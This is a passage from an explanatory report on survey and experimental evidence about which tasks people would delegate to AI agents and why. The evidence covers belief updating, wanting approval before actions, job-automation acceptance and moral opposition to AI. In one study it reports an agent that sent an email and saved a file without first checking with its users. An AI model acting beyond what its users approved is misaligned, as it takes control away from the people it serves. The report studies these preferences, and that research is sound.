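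This is good evidence that belief and delegation go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other, because Biswas and colleagues didn't assign beliefs at random. Someone who dislikes handing over decisions might both delegate less and give the AI a low rating. Still, the link remained after the researchers accounted for people's general trust in automation.

They also measured how quickly people learn from what they see, using Bayes' rule as the standard. Bayes' rule says how far evidence should change a belief. It combines what someone thought beforehand with how likely the evidence would be under each possibility. With a series of right and wrong answers, this can amount to keeping a tally. Suppose a traveller thinks an agent has a 50 percent chance of getting a booking right, and holds this view as firmly as if they had seen it make four bookings and get two right. The agent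 now gets one right. The tally becomes three out of five, so the traveller should now believe 60 percent. As a formula,

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n₀ is the number of imagined earlier bookings, and t counts the real ones. Here the change is (1 − 0.5) / (4 + 1) = 0.10, or 10 points.

Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as much as Bayes' rule implies. A traveller who responded like them would go from 50 to about 55 percent. After ten correct bookings in a row, the traveller's belief would reach only about 69 percent, compared with 86 percent (12 out of 14) under Bayes' rule.

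The exact figure of 0.52 needs some caution because of how the researchers calculated n₀. They asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 50 percent and predicts 60 percent after a right answer or 40 percent after a wrong one has an n₀ of 4. So the experiment partly compares how far people changed their beliefs with how far they said they would, and they may have exaggerated in advance. Careless predictions would also tend to push the estimate below 1. Strict checks on these predictions left 3,430 usable updates from 7,200 rounds. Looser checks kept more updates and gave similar estimates, between 0.47 and 0.49.

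Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If they finished one task rating its accuracy 10 points higher, they began the next rating it about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems a little harsh, since it was supposedly the same AI each time, and an assistant that is bad at one job may well be worse at others. But the habit can mislead people about real agents, whose abilities are uneven. Someone impressed by an agent's emails may let it book a flight without considering whether it can do that well.

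If people learn this slowly outside the laboratory, their beliefs will tend to lag behind when agents improve quickly. That would fit the small changes in Gallup's comparisons, although many other things could also explain them. In everyday life, people also rarely see the correct answer right away. A traveller whose agent pays $1,400 for a flight may never learn that another flight cost $1,100.

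People's willingness to use an agent depends on more than how well they believe it does a task. Mathur and colleagues described agents for homes and hospitals, such as one that notices when an elderly parent falls, and told participants to assume that each performed at least as well as an average human. Participants who considered current agents socially intelligent were still more willing to use the ones described, with a correlation of 0.40. They may not have fully accepted the assumption, or may just like AI more.

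Cost and convenience also affect whether people use AI. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which about 8 in 10 adults had at least some confidence in financial advisers' expertise, compared with about 3 in 10 for AI's. Yet among people who had sought financial advice in the past year, only about a third went to a professional adviser, and 1 in 5 used AI. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 20 percent of 1,106 employed adults said AI now handled at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Some of them may think the coworker or contractor did it better, but use AI because it costs less and is available at any hour.

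## Which tasks would people hand to an agent, and which would they keep?

People who already use AI would let an agent do much of their travel planning and message writing, but a good deal less of anything involving their mental health. Americans in general are much stricter about decisions institutions make about people. Fewer than one in ten would let AI have the final say on who gets a job, a loan or parole. High stakes explain only part of this, since more Americans refuse to work under an AI boss than oppose letting AI pick military targets. People also seem to care whether anyone can undo the agent's action, whether the task is worth doing for its own sake, and who decided to use AI.

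### Everyday tasks

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults about tasks in nine areas of life. Each person judged one task per area, picked at random from five. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"). Respondents also said what they would pay for an automated version of the task as a one-time service.

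| Area | How much AI should do (average, 0 to 4) | One-time payment (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 | $10 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 |
| Workplace | 1.96 | $15 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | $10 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | $5 |

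Even if these people were a random sample, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.15 points. Travel and communication are therefore tied, and the five areas from household to creative work are too close to rank. Mental health is clearly last, with 32 percent of respondents wanting AI to do none of the task, compared with 10 percent for travel. Respondents were more divided on personal finance than its average suggests, as 17 percent wanted AI to do everything and 19 percent wanted it to do nothing.

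Only one of the five travel tasks involved booking anything, so travel's high score doesn't show that people would let an agent spend their money. The others were comparing commutes, finding restaurants, following up on a lost bag and writing a packing list, which a traveller can ignore if it's bad. Free chatbots already write packing lists, which may be why people would pay so little for help with travel.

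When an agent would be spending money, people care about which part of the purchase it controls. In a survey by the consultancy Accenture, which advises companies on AI, 32 percent of consumers would let an agent make the final choice of what to buy within limits such as a budget. Only 9 percent would let it complete the purchase without their approval, according to TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?*

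The averages in the table are probably too high for the public as a whole. Wheeler and colleagues recruited through their own networks and Prolific, and accepted only people who had used AI before. Fifty-four percent of respondents used chatbots or similar tools at least daily, twice the share of Americans who use AI daily in the Rutgers University survey, and 62 percent had a positive attitude to AI. The order of the areas may be more reliable than the averages, but fewer than a tenth of respondents were 55 or older, and older people could well rank health differently.

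### Doing the work and having the last word

Respondents also rated how much they would trust different workers with each task, on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, they trusted a team of a human and an AI (3.43) hardly more than a human worker alone (3.41), but trusted both more than an AI agent alone (3.02).

Trust was also the strongest predictor of how much people wanted AI to do. Wheeler and colleagues estimated this with a regression that accounted for each person answering nine times and for differences between areas and respondents. Someone who rated their trust in the agent one point higher wanted about 0.47 points more automation on the scale from 0 to 4. Desired automation was also 0.20 points higher for each extra point of wanting the AI to lead, 0.16 points higher among people who had already used AI for the task, and 0.07 points higher for each extra point of expected savings.

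The figures for trust and leadership are less informative than they seem, because trusting an agent with a task and wanting it to take the lead is almost the same as wanting it to do the task. Past use of AI may make people more willing to hand over a task, but people may also first try AI on the tasks they are happiest to give away.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that a single scale from "human" to "automated" misses much of what people want, and they distinguish four things:

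- Execution is how much of the work the AI does.
- Collaboration is how much the person stays involved along the way.
- Leadership is how far the AI directs the activity.
- Authority is whether a person can still approve, review or overrule what matters.

An agent could do all the work of booking the trip to Washington and still let the traveller choose the route and confirm the payment. One respondent wanted this kind of arrangement for tasks such as scheduling medical appointments, with the AI finding and coordinating times but asking before it confirmed any of them.

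The distinction is useful, but the survey measures some parts of it better than others. The question about collaboration asked how much would be "needed for successful completion", so it partly measures how capable people think the AI is. No question with fixed answers covered authority. Wheeler and colleagues identified that theme in written answers to a question about how the AI should do the task, which people who wanted no AI at all were not asked. Of 2,156 usable comments, 66 percent asked the AI to help or advise, 48 percent asked it to do the task itself, and 26 percent asked for both. Only 9 percent explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps control of important decisions. The 9 percent is weak support for "often", although some people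 may have assumed the final decision would be theirs and so not mentioned it.

### Decisions about people

Nearly all of these tasks belonged to the person delegating them. People are much less willing to let an employer, a bank or a parole board delegate a decision about someone else. The Rutgers University survey, part of the National AI Opinion Monitor series, asked about five such decisions: whom to hire, whom to lend to, whom to admit to college, whom to release on parole and who gets a medical procedure first. For each, fewer than one in ten respondents would let an unsupervised AI decide, and about half (45 to 54 percent) wanted no AI involved.

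About half of respondents rejected AI even as an assistant in hiring and parole decisions, which goes well beyond wanting a human to have final authority. Just 34 percent for hiring and 26 percent for parole said that AI may assist without making the final decision. The published figures imply that at least 10 percent gave some other answer on parole. Some may have been unsure, and others may have accepted AI deciding under supervision.

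Americans had similar doubts in 2018. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, cites a Pew Research Center survey from that year about computer programs that score the risk of releasing someone on parole. In it, 56 percent found the programs unacceptable and 42 percent found them acceptable. A risk score only informs the parole board, so the closest figure from 2026 is the roughly half who would exclude AI. The surveys used different questions and samples, but they give little sign that eight years of progress in AI have made people more accepting of it.

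The share of adults in Switzerland who wanted humans to make decisions without any AI rose from 18 percent in early 2022 to 26 percent in the summer of 2023, according to *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers surveyed about 1,500 people each time, using quotas to match the population. Respondents chose among four levels of human control for seven kinds of decision, including loans, hiring and the release of prisoners. ChatGPT came out and AI received a great deal of news coverage between the two surveys, but the design can't show which of these, if either, changed people's minds.

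In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked people whether they would take a job in which their boss was an AI program that decided what they worked on and when. Eighty percent were unwilling and 15 percent were willing. Republicans (78 percent unwilling) and Democrats (84 percent) gave similar answers, as did the youngest adults, who say they know the most about AI. The question didn't mention any power to fire people or cut their pay, but it did reverse the usual arrangement by having the AI lead and the person do the work.

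In the same poll, only 51 percent opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 36 percent were in favour. Republicans supported it by 56 to 27 percent, while Democrats opposed it by 72 to 20. Opposition was 69 percent among Generation Z, the youngest adults, and 32 percent among people born before 1946.

The question about AI selecting military targets drew less opposition than the one about shifts and to-do lists, even though a wrong target can kill people and a bad work schedule rarely does. Something besides the stakes must therefore matter a lot to people, although the comparison is imperfect. Respondents were saying what they would accept for themselves in the question about work, and which policy they supported in the question about targets. "Select" could also mean proposing targets for an officer to approve. And the gap between the parties suggests that many people were partly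 expressing their feelings about the military or the government that commands it.

### Asking permission, even if it takes longer

Outside the United States, the best-known evidence on whether people want to approve an agent's actions first comes from Global Dialogues, a recurring international survey on AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten participants in the sixth round preferred systems that ask before acting, even if they are slower. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94 percent wanted a person to step in when the AI makes an error.

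The examples of "high-stakes settings" in this result are handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics, which carry different risks. An AI that suggests a medical action hasn't yet acted, and a family scheduling mistake is usually less serious than an emptied bank account. The summary doesn't give the exact question or say how much slower the system would be, so the eight in ten figure can't show how much speed people would give up for human control. Later experiments measured that trade-off.

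People can also like the idea of approving an agent's actions, then tire of being asked. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025) about using agents for multi-step tasks, one participant preferred doing the job alone to checking every step. Participants were content to confirm less often when an agent was accurate. How much people want to approve an agent's actions therefore seems to depend partly on how often they expect it to be wrong.

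The sample is less global than it sounds. In reply to a reader's question about the method, the Collective Intelligence Project described it as a "stratified representative sample" of 1,000 people from around 70 countries. Hadfield, who works for the same organisation, reports 1,037 people from about 60 countries in *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) and calls the method "online purposive sampling", meaning that the organisers choose whom to include rather than drawing names at random. Participants come from Prolific and spend 15 minutes to an hour on each session, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*.

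Hadfield calculates that the sixth round, once weighted by country, gender and age to resemble the world's population, is about as precise as a random sample of 202 people. A result of 80 percent would then have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so it would still be a large majority. But rural people are badly under-represented, and weighting can't add the views of people who never go online.

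Trust varied widely by region. In Asia, 32 percent trusted AI companies, while trust in government was relatively low. The pattern was reversed in Europe. Participants in Africa and the Middle East had moderate trust in AI but strongly wanted human oversight. North Americans were optimistic about innovation but doubted anyone would be held accountable. CIP says how much oversight people want often depends on whether their society trusts institutions or technology more.

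The summary gives only the overall figure for the question about permission, so it is unclear how each region answered. Answers could differ widely between regions. If a quarter of participants lived in a region where only half wanted to be asked, and 90 percent wanted to be asked everywhere else, the overall figure would still be 80 percent.

Many of the same people thought quite highly of AI's judgement. In the sixth round, 38 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, and the Collective Intelligence Project found nearly the same share, 36.6 percent, in the ninth. Someone can believe that an agent would choose well and still want it to ask first. Elected representatives were also among the least trusted groups in the survey, so doing better than them is a low bar.

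### What sets these tasks apart?

A small experiment suggests that people most want an agent to ask first when it is about to do something they can't take back. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can send email and change files, for five ordinary tasks. After each task, students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for emailing a professor and 2.40 for checking which file was the final version of a graded assignment, though the researchers had classed the assignment task as having the highest stakes. The other three tasks averaged between 2.50 and 2.85.

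All 20 students objected that the agent sent the email without checking with them first, although sending it was part of the task. One student said they had told it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which means regretting that the agent acted without approval, even if it did the job well.

However, the two tasks differ in more than reversibility. The email reached another person, and students rated the agent's work on it as less successful than on any other task. For the assignment, the agent only said which file to submit, and the student could look at it first. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment therefore can't show whether people care more about undoing an action or about who sees it. It does suggest that people don't need to approve high-stakes work in advance when the agent is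 only giving advice. Three quarters of Global Dialogues participants considered automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes very important, which also fits the idea that people worry less about errors they can reverse.

Reversibility can't be the whole explanation even in this experiment. Eight of the students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file when they had only asked for a schedule. Deleting a file takes a second, so they were probably reacting to the agent doing something they hadn't asked for. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models ask for approval when they should, treats this as a separate feature called scope, alongside stakes and reversibility. Three computer science students labelled all 156 of its scenarios, and the majority said the agent should act in 69 and ask for approval in 71. That split depends on which scenarios the researchers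 wrote, so it doesn't show how often people want agents to ask. But some of the scenarios are paired to change one feature at a time, such as moving a file to the trash and deleting it permanently, and pollsters could borrow this method, which none of the surveys here used.

The effect of privacy concerns is harder to assess. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who worried more about their data did not want less automation, once the regression accounted for the other factors. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the regression holds trust constant. If worries about data make someone distrust the agent, the effect shows up under trust instead of privacy. The regression also compares tasks within the same area, so it can't explain why people would delegate more of their travel than their mental health. Concern about privacy was highest for mental health and finance, but finance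 was in the middle of the ranking, and creative work was near the bottom despite raising little concern.

People's willingness to share data with an agent also depends on the purpose. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), researchers asked people which data an agent could use for tasks in eight areas, and deliberately included unneeded data in a quarter of the requests. The 203 participants, all in the United States, imagined a personal assistant in 2049, according to *PrivacySIM* (2026). The same person would often share a type of data, such as location, for one purpose but not for another, and participants seldom all agreed on a request. Asking only whether people would let an agent "use their data" therefore omits details that often change their answer.

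Some tasks lose their value when someone else does them. One of the mental health tasks was keeping a journal to process emotions, and having an agent write all of it would defeat the purpose. In the written answers about emotional distress, 92 percent wanted the AI to help or work alongside them. Creative work may rank low for a similar reason. Across all tasks, people who feared that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. Those who were "extremely worried" wanted AI to do about 0.3 points less than those who were "not at all worried", a third of the gap between travel and mental health. Learning a language also takes personal effort, yet learning ranked third. Perhaps respondents pictured an AI that makes flashcards and corrects their grammar while they do the learning themselves.

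It probably also matters who chose the AI. A traveller who delegates a booking has decided to use an agent, can set its limits and can stop using it. A job applicant usually hasn't agreed to the use of AI, and the employer gets the savings. Wheeler and colleagues found no link between wanting automation and how much a task affects "the people you care about", but this is weak evidence about hiring or parole, where the decision usually affects a stranger. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) points out that people who are the target of a decision react differently from those who watch it. Respondents to the Rutgers questions could have imagined themselves as the applicant, the employer or neither. Quinnipiac's respondents had to imagine being supervised by an AI themselves, which may help explain why so many refused.

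Hiring would be a good case for separating these explanations. The workplace tasks in Wheeler's survey included sorting job applicants for an employer, but fewer than 60 people on average judged each task, too few for a useful comparison. Researchers could ask the same people about the same hiring system twice, once as the manager who would save time and once as the applicant. The stakes for the applicant, the data and the chance of an appeal would stay the same, so a difference between the answers would show how much people's views depend on which side of the decision they are on.

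## Does resistance fade when AI does the job better than people?

Much of it does, at least when people imagine the better AI. In a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School, 30 percent of occupations had majority support for automation with current AI. That rose to 58 percent when respondents imagined an AI that was better and cheaper than human workers. About 12 percent, including clergy and childcare workers, stayed off limits on moral grounds. In other surveys, most people who oppose a particular use of AI say that proof of its benefits wouldn't change their minds. These findings are compatible because opponents are usually a minority, and a few converts can be enough to produce a majority. It is less certain whether people would welcome a better AI once it arrived.

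### Two kinds of objection

Some people may object to an agent sorting job applicants because they think it does so badly. This performance-based objection should fade as AI improves. Others may think a person should judge applicants however well an agent does it, and better AI does not address this principled objection.

Many people object to AI on both practical and moral grounds. For *Morally Repugnant AI?*, Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to generative AI, and why. Some reasons were practical, such as inaccurate answers or outdated training data, and others were about honesty or fairness. One academic used AI to get the key points for a lecture but wouldn't let it write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". That objection would remain even if a better AI wrote a better lecture, because the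 lecture still wouldn't be the academic's own work.

Researchers can try to separate objections about performance from objections on principle by telling people to assume that the AI is better and then asking again. If someone changes their answer, their objection was at least partly about performance. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the person may object on principle, doubt the assumption, or care about something that "better" leaves out. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports that people's judgments depend on perceived risk and benefit, but also on dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability, concerns that a more capable AI might not resolve.

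Worry about unemployment isn't clearly a complaint about performance or an objection in principle. A person who opposes automated checkouts because cashiers need the work isn't complaining that the machine does the job badly, and might accept it if every cashier found a better job. But this objection grows stronger as the machine gets cheaper and more capable, so testing whether resistance fades as AI improves would make it look principled.

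### 940 occupations, judged twice

Friis and Riley applied this test to most kinds of paid work in *Performance or Principle*, a working paper from October 2025. They surveyed 2,357 US adults, using quotas to match the population. Each person rated 10 occupations drawn at random from 940, for 23,570 ratings in total. According to slides by Downes and colleagues, respondents saw each occupation's official title and description, then said whether AI, given its current capabilities, should assist workers with the core tasks and whether it should fully automate them. They then answered again, imagining that AI could outperform humans in those tasks at a much lower cost.

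The share of occupations with majority support for automation rose from 30.0 percent with current AI to 58.3 percent with an imagined AI that does the job better than people. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* concludes that much of the public's hesitation is about performance and that acceptance will grow as AI improves.

These are percentages of occupations, not people. If support for automating bakers' work rose from 48 to 52 percent, that would add one occupation to the total, just as a rise from 20 to 80 percent would. So the near-doubling doesn't show that a large share of people changed their minds, because support for automating many of these occupations could have started just below half and risen only slightly.

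Each occupation also had only about 25 ratings, so the level of support for any one of them has a margin of error of about 20 points. The study is therefore much more reliable on how many occupations people would automate than on which ones. Chance errors in such small groups misclassify some occupations as having or lacking majority support, which tends to pull both totals towards 50 percent. The true rise may therefore be somewhat larger than 28 points.

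Respondents answered the two versions one after the other and could easily see what had changed, so some may have raised their support because the new description seemed to call for it. That description also combined better work with a much lower cost, so the study can't show how much either would have raised support alone. Lower prices may have persuaded some people who cared little about quality.

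People showed little resistance to AI as an aid, and their support hardly depended on how good it was. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports 94 percent support for current AI and nearly 96 percent for the advanced version. The article describes these as shares of respondents, although the matching figures for automation are shares of occupations.

This looks very different from the Rutgers University survey, in which about half of respondents wanted no AI involved in hiring or parole decisions. But Rutgers asked about five decisions that can change someone's life, while most of the 940 occupations don't involve such decisions. People can be happy for a transport planner to use AI and still not want it used in parole decisions.

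### The jobs that stay off limits

To find principled objections, Friis and Riley measured what they call moral repugnance in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Economists and sociologists use the idea to explain why societies forbid some transactions that both buyer and seller may want, such as organ sales. Respondents rated seven statements about each occupation, for example that machines should never do the job, however good AI gets. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. The paper lists scores from both ends of the scale.

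| High repugnance | Score | Low repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

Difficulty doesn't explain this ranking, since biostatistics takes years of training and scores less than half as high as childcare. The jobs on the left probably rank there for different reasons. A football match between machines would defeat the purpose of having athletes. A hearing officer's decision would still serve its purpose if an AI made it, but people may want someone they can hold to account. Respondents told that an AI outperforms judges may not assume that it is fairer. Myers and Everett, in *Is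 an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, point out that a more intelligent machine isn't necessarily more moral.

Friis and Riley called an occupation morally repugnant if the whole 95 percent confidence interval around its average score lay above 4, the midpoint of the scale. About 12 percent of occupations met this standard. They called an occupation permissible if its whole interval lay below 4, and called the rest ambivalent.

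The 12 percent therefore depends partly on how many ratings each occupation received. If individual scores for an occupation typically varied by 1.7 points around the average (the standard deviation), the occupation would need an average of about 4.7 to count as repugnant with 25 ratings, but only about 4.3 with 100. A larger survey would probably move some ambivalent occupations into the repugnant group and others into the permissible one.

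One of the seven statements was about feeling betrayed on learning that AI was used in the job. Some people who agree with it may object only to the secrecy and accept an AI therapist that is open about being an AI. To that extent, the scale overstates how many objections would remain if AI were better and honestly labelled.

Even with the imagined AI, almost 42 percent of occupations lacked majority support for automation, far more than the 12 percent where respondents as a group found it clearly repugnant. So for at least 30 percent of occupations, automation lacked majority support without being clearly repugnant to the group. The Harvard article's examples of jobs that technical progress alone wouldn't open to automation include nuclear reactor operators and bakers. Respondents may have doubted that any AI would be safe enough to operate a reactor, whatever the survey told them to assume.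 For bakers, they may have been thinking of lost jobs, or may just like bread made by a person.

Friis and Riley also found that occupations facing public resistance to AI tend to pay more and to disproportionately employ White and female workers. If the public decided which jobs survived, it would tend to protect people who already earn more, though childcare is an exception.

### Opponents who say they won't change their minds

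*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper based on four studies, gives a less optimistic picture of whether better performance would win people over. In surveys of representative samples of Americans, between 6 and 44 percent opposed AI outright, depending on the application. Most of these opponents gave three kinds of answers that psychologists treat as signs of a moral conviction:

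- Consequence insensitivity means opposing something however large its benefits or small its risks.
- Quantity insensitivity means thinking that a little of it is as wrong as a lot.
- Universalism means thinking it is wrong everywhere, whatever the local customs.

Objections to unreliable software are usually different. Someone who rejects a legal chatbot because it invents court cases should accept one that doesn't, and should prefer one that invents ten cases to one that invents a thousand.

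The pattern may not hold for every use of AI. An earlier version of the paper covered four applications and found that most opponents of three of them (AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI) disregarded risks and benefits. Art and companionship are close to jobs that Friis and Riley's respondents wanted to keep for people, such as artist and therapist.

The paper also reports that one underlying factor best explains people's moral opposition across the applications. The researchers used structural equation modelling, which tests whether a small number of unobserved traits can account for the correlations between many answers. With a single trait, person i's answer to question j is roughly

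answer = λⱼ × Fᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where Fᵢ is how strongly the person moralizes AI in general, λⱼ is how closely question j reflects that trait, and eᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the answer. With answers and the trait on a standard scale, two questions should then have a correlation of λⱼ × λₖ. For example, if λ were 0.8 for AI art and 0.7 for AI companions, the correlation between opposing one and opposing the other would be 0.56.

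A single factor fits people's answers well, which suggests that those who condemn one AI application tend to condemn the others too. If people weighed each application separately, their answers would probably be less correlated. Someone might, for example, oppose AI art because it imitates living artists but see no problem with a legal chatbot.

Finding a single factor doesn't show that it is a moral feeling. People could also oppose AI art, companions and legal tools alike because they distrust technology companies in general or believe AI never works properly. The three signs of moral conviction are better evidence that the opposition is moral. A single factor also doesn't mean that people see all uses as equally bad, since opposition ranged from 6 to 44 percent. The factor describes how people differ, while Friis and Riley's ranking describes how occupations differ, so a strong critic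 and an enthusiast can both object more to an AI priest than to an AI file clerk.

The opponents typically gave practical reasons for their position. The researchers suspect that moral intuition comes first and the arguments follow. This idea comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks people often reason like a lawyer defending a client, according to *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*. That may be right for many opponents, but a simpler explanation for some is that they chose the reasons most likely to persuade others. A vegetarian who thinks killing animals is wrong may talk about health at dinner for the same reason. People can also sincerely hold both moral and practical reasons.

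A principled objection to AI may be reasonable. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that opposing AI whatever its consequences could be reasonable, then asks whether it is. For example, few people would want a defender of jury trials to give up that view as soon as a computer convicted the right person more often.

### How both findings can be true

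If 100 people were asked about automating an occupation, 45 might be in favour and 55 against, with 35 of the opponents saying that nothing would change their minds. If AI then improved enough to persuade the other 20, support would rise to 65. Friis and Riley would count one more occupation with majority support, although nearly two thirds of the original opponents would still be against automating it.

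Outright opponents are usually a smaller group than that. In the moralization study, only 44 percent opposed even the least popular application outright. If "most" opponents means more than half, the people who would reject an application whatever its benefits could be as few as 3 percent of the public for the least controversial application and 22 percent for the most controversial.

The two studies also measure different attitudes. Supporting full automation of an occupation is a bigger step than not opposing the use of AI, and many people fall between the two. Those people have no fixed objection, so a better AI may win them over quite easily. And because Friis and Riley classify occupations by their average score, their method can hide individual moral objections. If a fifth of respondents thought automating cashiers was deeply wrong and everyone else thought it was fine, the occupation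 would count as permissible. So the 12 percent is not an estimate of how much opposition to AI is principled.

### A scan read by AI, a doctor or both

In its March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University asked how people would want their medical scans read if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Three percent would rely only on the AI, 14 percent only on a human, and 81 percent on both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, saw this as a sign that people lack trust in AI, which is one of at least three possible explanations.

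Even when AI has been shown to do a job better, people may not believe the result, or may not believe it applies to them. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* cites earlier evidence that people resist medical AI because they think it can't account for what is unique about their own health. A patient with an unusual medical history could accept that the AI is better on average and still want a doctor to review their case.

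But distrust alone would lead people to choose the human, and few did. In the same poll, 27 percent said they could hardly ever trust information from AI. About 20 percent of the sample chose only a human, chose only AI or gave no answer, so at least about 7 percent hardly ever trust information from AI and still want it to help read their scans.

Distrust better explains the 14 percent who wanted only a human. Women were more likely than men to want this (17 against 10 percent), and people with household incomes under $50,000 were about twice as likely as richer people. The same groups were less likely to think that AI will do more good than harm in health care. Among women, 35 percent thought so, compared with 51 percent of men. These comparisons are between groups, so they don't prove that the doubters themselves chose the human, but it seems likely.

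A second explanation is that people think two readers are better than one, and they may well be right. Suppose the AI misses 5 cancers in 100 and the doctor misses 12. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.6 cancers in 100 (0.05 × 0.12), so following up whatever either of them spots would catch nearly every cancer. In practice the gain would be smaller because some tumours are hard for anyone to see. There would also be more false alarms. Still, someone who accepts that the AI is more accurate than a doctor can sensibly choose both.

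The benefit disappears if the doctor always has the final say and never changes their opinion. The pair would then miss 12 cancers in 100, more than the AI would miss alone. Quinnipiac University didn't say whose judgment would prevail if the doctor and the AI disagreed, so respondents could assume the best arrangement.

People may value a human's involvement for its own sake, perhaps because a person can explain a diagnosis and answer for a mistake. Schenk, Müller and Keiser had 578 people rate how morally acceptable it was for different agents to perform tasks such as cancer diagnosis. Participants rated AI as less acceptable than a human, and an ordinary computer program as no more acceptable than AI. However, they were more accepting of AI in high-status organisations, which suggests that reputation can partly make up for the lack of a person. Some of the gap between AI and humans may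 also reflect expected performance, unless participants assumed that the AI was as accurate as the human.

*A moral Turing test* found that people were less likely to agree with moral judgments they believed came from AI, whoever had actually written them. This suggests a preference for human involvement regardless of quality, but participants were guessing the source, so some may have attributed judgments to AI because they disagreed with them.

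The second explanation probably accounts for more of the 81 percent than the others, because respondents gave up nothing by choosing both and "combination" sounds safe. The poll can't confirm this, but changing the question would help distinguish the explanations. If people were just as happy with a second, independent AI as with a doctor, they would mainly want a second reading. If they chose the AI alone after seeing its results at their own hospital, they had doubted the evidence that it worked. If they still wanted a doctor after learning that the doctor's involvement made the reading less accurate, they would be accepting lower accuracy to keep human control, which is a control premium.

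### Is it wrong to create AI at all?

People can also oppose AI as a whole on principle. In their October 2025 survey, Eom and colleagues asked Americans how much they agreed with five moral statements about AI. The table combines the three levels of agreement into one figure and the three levels of disagreement into another.

| Statement about AI | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating it is wrong, regardless of the potential benefits | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
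| Humanity should not have the power to create it | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| Creating it is a matter of right and wrong | 24.2% | 36.8% | 39.0% |
| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of it | 26.7% | 29.6% | 43.8% |
| Not creating it would be irresponsible, given the potential benefits | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |

About a quarter of Americans say that no benefit could make creating AI right, but this probably overestimates firm opposition. Half of them only "somewhat" agreed, which fits poorly with a view that allows no exceptions, and just 7.1 percent of the sample strongly agreed. Slightly more people said that creating AI is wrong than said that it is a moral issue, so some of them may have meant that it is unwise rather than immoral.

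People who object to AI in strong moral terms don't always want it stopped. In the same survey, 59.4 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should never be crossed. So at least a third of the sample believes this but doesn't agree that creating AI is wrong.

The 26.5 percent would not necessarily refuse every use of AI. Someone may wish AI had never been invented and still want the most accurate reading of their scan, even if AI produces it. Others may see nothing wrong with creating AI but be appalled by an AI priest.

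### Can people predict how they would react?

These results all depend on people knowing how they would respond to an AI they haven't used. "It's easy for respondents to say all this hypothetically," Riley said in the Harvard article, and people may be less comfortable when automation actually starts. The survey didn't ask whether people would be comfortable with AI taking over their own occupations, where many would feel the change first.

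People who say they would refuse to use AI seem fairly good at predicting their own behaviour. The moralization researchers invited earlier participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which they could use AI. Those who had moralized AI more were more reluctant to use it, even when it would have helped them. An increase of one standard deviation in moralization, roughly the gap between an average person and someone more opposed than five sixths of the sample, was associated with 42 percent less use. If an average person used AI in 50 cases out of 100, the stronger opponent would use it in about 29. The researchers didn't make anyone more or less opposed, so another attitude, such as distrust, could explain part of the difference.

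There is less evidence that people who expect to accept a better AI actually will. A survey can tell them that the AI is better, but in life they have to find out for themselves, and Biswas and colleagues' experiment suggests that they may be slow to do so. Opinion can also harden against AI while it improves, as it did in Switzerland after ChatGPT came out. Neither study tracked people as AI overtook humans at a particular job, so they don't refute the 58 percent figure, but they do suggest that acceptance could lag well behind performance.

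Repeating the first question of Friis and Riley's survey with the same people could test whether they correctly predicted how they would react to better AI. The question was about AI's current capabilities, which have grown a great deal since 2025, especially in programming. Support for automating programmers should therefore have moved towards the level they predicted for a better AI. If it hasn't, either people haven't noticed the improvement or they were wrong about how they would react to it. Asking them how well AI now writes code would help show which.

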